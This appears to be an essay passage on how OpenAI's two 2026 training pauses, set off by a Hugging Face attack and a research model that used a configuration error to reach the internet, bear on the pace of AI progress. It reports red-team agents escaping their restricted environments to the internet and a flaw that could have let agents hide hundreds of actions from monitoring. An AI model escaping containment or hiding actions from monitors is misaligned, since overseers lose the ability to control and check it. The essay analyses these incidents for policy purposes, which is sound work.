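A harmful system that comes first might delay the general one by frightening people into slowing down. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the best evidence so far of how long that delay might be.

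After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

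The two pauses add up to 25 days. METR's time horizon for software tasks had been doubling about every five months, so 25 days is roughly a sixth of a doubling. The true delay could be longer, because some work took more time to restart, or shorter, because researchers could do other things while they waited.

The lasting effects may matter more. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI also abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. But Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic and Google had released new models too. The search slowed a little at OpenAI and continued at the other companies.

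Competition helps explain why the pauses were short. During the August pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to "prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that expects its rivals to build the same thing gains little safety by stopping alone. Companies could slow down together if they could check on each other. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, asked others to do the same, and proposed using these figures as a shared measure of pace.

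Holding back a release also doesn't stop the search, because researchers can use an internal model to build the next one. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to halt training. The Hugging Face attack came from models under test, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

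The pauses may have done more to reduce danger than to delay general intelligence. During the second one, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents got out of their restricted environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI resumed training only after fixing the flaws they had used. This gives some support to the sceptics who expect early failures to make later ones less likely. But the September incident happened after OpenAI had tightened its security in response to the July attack. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and they have not verified OpenAI's repairs.

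Like the 737 MAX crashes, a catastrophe would probably bring a much stronger reaction than these incidents did, including from governments. But fear of AI attacks can also be a reason to build more capable AI. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and a company that relies on AI for defence will not want its models to be less capable than the attackers' models.
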